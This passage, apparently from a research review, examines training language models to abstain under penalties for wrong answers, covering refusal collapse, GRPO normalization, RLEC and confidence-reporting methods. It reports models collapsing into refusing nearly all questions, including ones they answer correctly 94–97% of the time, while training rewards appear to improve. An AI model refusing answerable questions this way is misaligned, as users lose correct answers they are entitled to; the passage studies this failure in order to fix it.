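| 1 | 6% | 46% | 24% |
| 2 | 8% | 79% | 74% |
| 5 | 13% | 93% | 94% |
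| 10 | 34% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

On MedQA, 11 larger models had never abstained at any stated penalty, so training had an effect that prompting didn't. The penalty stated in the medical prompts can't explain the difference, because before the penalty training, raising it from 1 to 5 changed the small model's abstention rate on MedMCQA only from 6.6% to 5.9%.

The models also tended to decline questions they were more likely to get wrong. The mathematics model trained at a penalty of 1 usually declined 154 of the problems, and the model trained without a penalty got only 34% of those right, compared with 88% overall. At every penalty from 1 to 5 on the medical questions, and from 1 to 10 on the mathematics, the share of answers that were right exceeded the threshold. These models therefore scored above zero, whereas the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues prompted did not at thresholds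 of 0.75 and 0.9.

Near-total refusal on the medical questions at a penalty of 10 may be close to correct, because none of the medical models got more than 87% of its answers right and the threshold for answering is 91%. But on the puzzles, the refusal at a penalty of 20 was a failure of training.

### How training can collapse into refusal

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how such a failure can happen. Suppose the model answers a question with probability a, which depends on an internal score v through a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Raising v makes an answer more likely. The expected reward is a[p − (1 − p)L], and its slope with respect to v is

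a(1 − a)[p − (1 − p)L].

The bracketed term is positive above the threshold and negative below it, as Chow's rule requires. But the factor a(1 − a) shrinks toward zero as the model stops answering, from 0.25 when a is 0.5 to about 0.001 when a is 0.001. A model that almost never answers therefore learns almost nothing from the reward.

Developers often add an anchor that penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior, and one might expect this to pull it back. If v₀ is the original score and β the strength of the anchor, the anchor's pull on v is

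−a(1 − a)β(v − v₀).

It contains the same shrinking factor, so the anchor stops working just when the model needs it.

This alone wouldn't make a model decline questions it can answer, because the reward pushes v up on those questions. The collapse also requires that questions share internal settings and that answering everything loses points on average. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and the penalty is 4.5 points. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on each easy question but loses 3.4 on each hard one, for an overall average loss of about 1.5. If a shared setting controls how often the model answers, the larger losses on hard questions push it down for all questions.

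The average reward then rises from −1.5 toward 0, so the training curve seems to show improvement, but the best policy would answer only the easy half and earn 0.225 points per question. Che and colleagues show that if each question had its own separate setting, training would approach Chow's rule instead of collapsing.

The researchers tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points. The model had to begin its response with one of two tokens, one that started an answer and one that refused. On 500 held-out questions that the model was good at, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. The hard questions had caused the refusals on the easy ones. In a control run that removed the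 reward signal from the hard questions only, the median probability stayed at 1.000.

In a single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of answering also fell to near zero within ten steps and stayed there for about 6,000 steps before recovering. By the end, the median was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65.

Training doesn't always collapse into abstaining on everything, even when answering everything would lose points. The medical model of Mohamadi and colleagues started with about 48% of its answers right, so answering everything would have lost points at penalties of 2 and 5. After 150 steps, it still answered some questions at both penalties, and mostly correctly. Their puzzle model trained at a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but on only about 10% by step 300. One likely reason these results differ from those of Che and colleagues is that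 these models reasoned before deciding whether to abstain, so the decision could depend on how the attempt had gone, while Che and colleagues' model had to decide with its first token.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c, and a separate program declines the answer afterwards if c is below the threshold. The reward is

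α × correct + 1 − (correct − c)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes it best to report the true probability p. The weight α has to be above 1, because the squared term alone can reward wrong answers. With α = 0, a model that accurately reports a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average, but it would earn 0.91 by lowering that chance to 10% and reporting 10%. With α = 2, the same change would lower its reward from 1.39 to 1.11.

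With this reward and α = 2, the 1.5B model's confidence was high enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model's confidence was high enough to answer 98% of questions, and its accuracy reached 94%. The researchers read both models' confidence from their internal states, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn to report its confidence as reliably in words.

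Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar reward by a different route. They scaled the scoring rule so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, then averaged it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model that reports confidence c answers at every threshold up to c and abstains above it, which gives an average reward of

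2c × correct − c².

If the model's true chance of being right is p, this averages 2cp − c², which is largest when c = p. It equals Che and colleagues' reward with α = 1, apart from a constant. Training on the average prepares a model for every threshold without stating any of them during training.

This approach makes the system's abstention follow the threshold, but the program applies it rather than the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues adopted this approach after failing to train a model to follow a threshold in its prompt.

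### One model told the penalty in its prompt

In that earlier attempt, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt with the matching penalty, and used that penalty in the reward. After up to 60 training steps, they tested the model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. Its abstention rate barely changed with the stated threshold, and it often refused even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

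Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with a single mathematics model. They drew the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with each higher penalty, but by only 8 percentage points in total, compared with 34 points across the five separately trained models.

Their explanation is that a model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same expected reward as if the penalty were always 3.6, the average of the five values. It can already earn a reasonable reward by answering only when its confidence is above about 0.78, the threshold suited to that average. It then has to learn during training that adjusting to the stated penalty earns more. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 scored slightly better than the model trained with varying penalties.

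### How the penalty disappears during training

He and colleagues trace the earlier failure to a step in GRPO, the algorithm that Wu, Liu and colleagues used. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. This division can erase the size of the penalty.

Suppose a group of eight replies contains one wrong answer and seven abstentions. The table shows how strongly training discourages the wrong answer at three thresholds. The last two columns leave out the division, and the final one also multiplies all rewards by 1 − t.

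| Threshold t | Penalty L | With division | Without division | Without division, rewards multiplied by 1 − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.65 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −2.65 | −0.88 | −0.44 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.65 | −7.88 | −0.79 |

With division, a wrong answer counts the same at every threshold in any group with only two different rewards. If all eight replies earn the same reward, the group has no effect. Only groups with a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention preserve information about the size of the penalty, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

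Che and colleagues had found the same problem two months earlier, in cases where the model seldom answers. If the one answer in the group above were right, training would encourage it by 2.65, as much as it discourages a wrong one. Answering then becomes more likely whenever the model is right more than half the time, so training has the same effect as if the penalty were 1, whatever the stated penalty.

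Comparing replies within a group causes problems for other reward designs too. *TIAR* (2026) examines a larger reward for abstaining on hard questions. In a group with one right answer worth 1 point, three wrong answers worth −1 each and four abstentions worth 0, the right answer scores 1.25 points above the group's average. If each abstention is worth 0.5 instead, the average rises and the right answer is only 1 point above it, so the model learns less from its rare successes. In a test of this design, accuracy fell by 0.76%.

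The division can't explain the weak response that Mohamadi and colleagues found, because they used a version of the algorithm without it. Their training may have been too short. It ran for 150 steps of 256 questions each, whereas He and colleagues trained for nearly 600 steps of the same size. He and colleagues' model began to treat a threshold of 0.9 differently from lower ones only about halfway through training.

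### Training with explicit confidence targets

He and colleagues call their method RLEC. Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a threshold t for each question. With probability 10% it is 0, and otherwise it is a random value between 0 and 0.9, rounded to two decimals.
2. Put the threshold in the prompt, which instructs the model to reason step by step and answer only if it is at least that confident. Otherwise it should write "I am not sure."
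3. Have the model write eight replies to the question.
4. Give each reply a reward of 1 if it is right, 0 if it abstains and −t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, then multiply all eight rewards by (1 − t)^b. At t = 0, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.
5. Subtract the group's average reward from each reply's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.
6. Make replies with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

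The exponent b starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by the end of training. Multiplying every reward for a question by the same positive number changes how much that question influences the model, but not which decision is best. With b = 0, the full penalty applies, so questions with high thresholds can dominate the training and make it unstable. With b = 1, a wrong answer loses at most one point.

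He and colleagues also tested what happens without each part. When they restored the division or kept b at 1, abstention rates at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were nearly identical throughout training. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds fairly early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b at 0.5, it distinguished them clearly only after about 400 steps. They also reproduced the original failure of Wu, Liu and colleagues, and doubling the group size to 16 replies didn't fix it. These comparisons are good evidence for He and colleagues' explanation, although they trained each version only once.

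The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions. Half were mathematics problems, and half came from HotpotQA, where the model answers from a set of paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of the relevant paragraphs from many of the HotpotQA questions. Averaged over eight test sets, the share of questions the model answered fell from about 81% at a threshold of 0.1 to 51% at 0.9, while the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. Abstention rates hardly changed in three comparison models. One was trained with the usual reward, one with a fixed penalty of 1, and one with the method of Wu, Liu and colleagues.

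This response is much larger than the 8 points in the experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues. The model also lost little knowledge. When told to answer everything, it got 57.4% of all test questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with the usual reward. But the average accuracy of 81% at a threshold of 0.9 is still too low.

### Thresholds that training didn't include

A model could memorize how often to answer at each training threshold without learning what the number means. Testing it at thresholds not used in training helps to show whether it has only memorized these rates.

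He and colleagues tested RLEC on AIME problems at thresholds up to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, with 1,024 replies per problem at each threshold. Training had used the same steps from 0 to 0.90, so only the last few thresholds were new. The abstention rate kept rising smoothly above 0.90, apart from small dips that are probably noise, and the accuracy of the answers generally met the threshold. This is encouraging, but thresholds so close to the training range are not a hard test. The reported rates are also averages, which can hide reversals on single questions.

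Moon tested larger gaps by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B Instruct on example replies to 2,276 trivia questions instead of using rewards. In the examples, the model answered when its estimated chance of being right, converted to a realistic probability as in the main study, was above the stated threshold, and replied "I don't know" otherwise. Moon trained one version at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and another at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives coverage on 1,000 other questions.

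| Stated threshold | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% (new) | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% (new) | 5% (new) |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, although the lower threshold calls for more answers. Moon found reversals on 14.6% of questions. The model had trained on only two thresholds, and only 3.3% of its training examples at 0.9 contained an answer. It may therefore have learned little more than to answer sometimes at one threshold and almost never at the other.

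After training on four thresholds, the model's coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, and reversals dropped to 0.1% of questions. At each of four new thresholds, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8, coverage lay between the rates at the neighboring training thresholds. The model scored above zero at 0.4 and 0.6, but at 0.75 it did no better than never answering. At the trained threshold of 0.5 it was too cautious, answering 27% of the questions when the rule behind its training examples called for 36%. This second version also had 50% more training examples than the first, and Moon trained it only once, so the improvement may not come from the additional thresholds alone.

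Training on closely spaced thresholds across the range therefore seems to help, both in Moon's experiment and in RLEC. Neither shows that a model can apply the rule to thresholds far outside the range it trained on.

### The same threshold in new words

Even Moon's second version, which had almost no reversals, depended on the exact prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised its coverage at t = 0.75 to 93%. Coverage for the version trained at two thresholds rose from 1% to between 93% and 94%. The added instruction shouldn't affect whether a model answers, but both versions had learned to answer every question when the prompt stated no rule, and an unfamiliar prompt may have led them to do the same.

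Moon also stated the penalty in points instead of as a threshold. With penalties of 1, 3 and 4, the version trained at two thresholds answered between 32% and 42% of the questions, and it didn't answer fewer as the penalty rose. It had learned to respond to percentages in one particular sentence, but not to an equivalent rule stated in points.

RLEC might have the same weakness. He and colleagues trained and tested the model with one wording, which stated only the required confidence, not a penalty in points. Their results don't show whether the model would abstain more if a user raised a penalty from 1 to 9, or whether an added request for brevity would undo the training. Varying the wording during training might help, but none of these studies tried it.

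### New kinds of questions

RLEC transferred unevenly to questions unlike its training data. The table shows the results by test set. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the stated threshold, t, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9 and counted as zero where accuracy met the threshold. In the score columns, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The last column is for a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

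| Test set | Accuracy when answering everything, 4B | Shortfall, 4B | Score, 4B | Score, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92% | 0 points | 0.477 | 0.504 |
| MATH-500 | 71% | 0 points | 0.333 | 0.353 |
| AIME 2024 | 20% | 9 points | 0.056 | 0.091 |
| HotpotQA | 68% | 1 point | 0.264 | 0.258 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 67% | 2 points | 0.262 | 0.336 |
| GPQA | 36% | 16 points | −0.016 | 0.112 |
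| AA-Omniscience (facts) | 14% | 26 points | −0.048 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 5% | 38 points | −0.107 | −0.132 |

The smaller model did well on mathematics and HotpotQA, which it had trained on, and on the science questions in MMLU-Pro, which it hadn't. On GPQA and both sets of factual questions, it scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because the model scored above zero on AIME even though it got only 20% of those problems right when it had to answer, a lower share than on GPQA. A failed attempt at a mathematics problem may leave signs of error in the model's reasoning that a false memory does not. The larger model scored above zero on GPQA but not on the factual sets.

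Even on those sets, RLEC training helped. A model trained with the usual reward scored −0.213 on SimpleQA Verified, about twice the loss of the smaller RLEC model. But RLEC's weakness on these sets matters because models most often invent facts on these kinds of questions.

Moon's version trained at two thresholds failed in the opposite direction on SimpleQA Verified, abstaining on all 300 questions at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. That may be nearly right for a model that knows so few of the answers, but it doesn't show that the model recognized its own ignorance. In a control, Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples based on another model's confidence, and it chose which questions to answer about as well as when trained on its own. The training seems to have taught it which questions are hard for models in general. But with Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own confidence worked slightly better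 than training on another model's, although Moon ran this test only once.

### Deciding inside or outside the model

A program that applies the threshold outside the model avoids some of these problems. Fixed confidence estimates rule out reversals, and the wording of the scoring rule doesn't matter because the model never sees it. The comparison then depends on how good the confidence estimates are.

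Mohamadi and colleagues and He and colleagues compared their methods with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence in words using a reward like the one Wu, Liu and colleagues derived. On competition mathematics at a penalty of 10, the specially trained model got 63% of the problems right and 3% wrong. RLCR with an outside threshold also got 3% wrong but only 43% right. At a penalty of 1, the two performed nearly equally.

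Rounding probably explains part of this gap. He and colleagues found that their RLCR model gave its confidence only in tenths. At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.909, so a program would decline every answer with a stated confidence of 0.9. The results of Mohamadi and colleagues fit this pattern. Their RLCR model abstained on 13.2% of problems at a penalty of 2, 13.3% at 5, and 54.7% at 10.

The results are closer in He and colleagues' own comparison. Over all test questions, RLCR scored 0.235 and RLEC 0.214 with the 4B model, and RLCR scored 0.236 and RLEC 0.261 with the 30B model.

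Training a model to state its confidence can also fail. When Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to do so, two of three runs produced a model that gave 29% confidence for nearly every answer. Any threshold would then accept or decline almost all of that model's answers. The same training worked on Qwen2.5-7B, where applying a threshold of 0.75 outside the model gave a positive score.

The best method Moon tried for OLMo 3 was to have a program apply the threshold to the original model's converted estimates, without fine-tuning. At t = 0.6 this method scored 0.079 points per question, compared with 0.048 for the model trained at four thresholds, but at t = 0.9 its score was slightly below zero. The conversion needed questions with known answers. At t = 0.75, 100 of them were too few for a positive score, while 200 were enough. Moon's tests on PopQA showed that these questions also have to resemble the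 ones users will ask.
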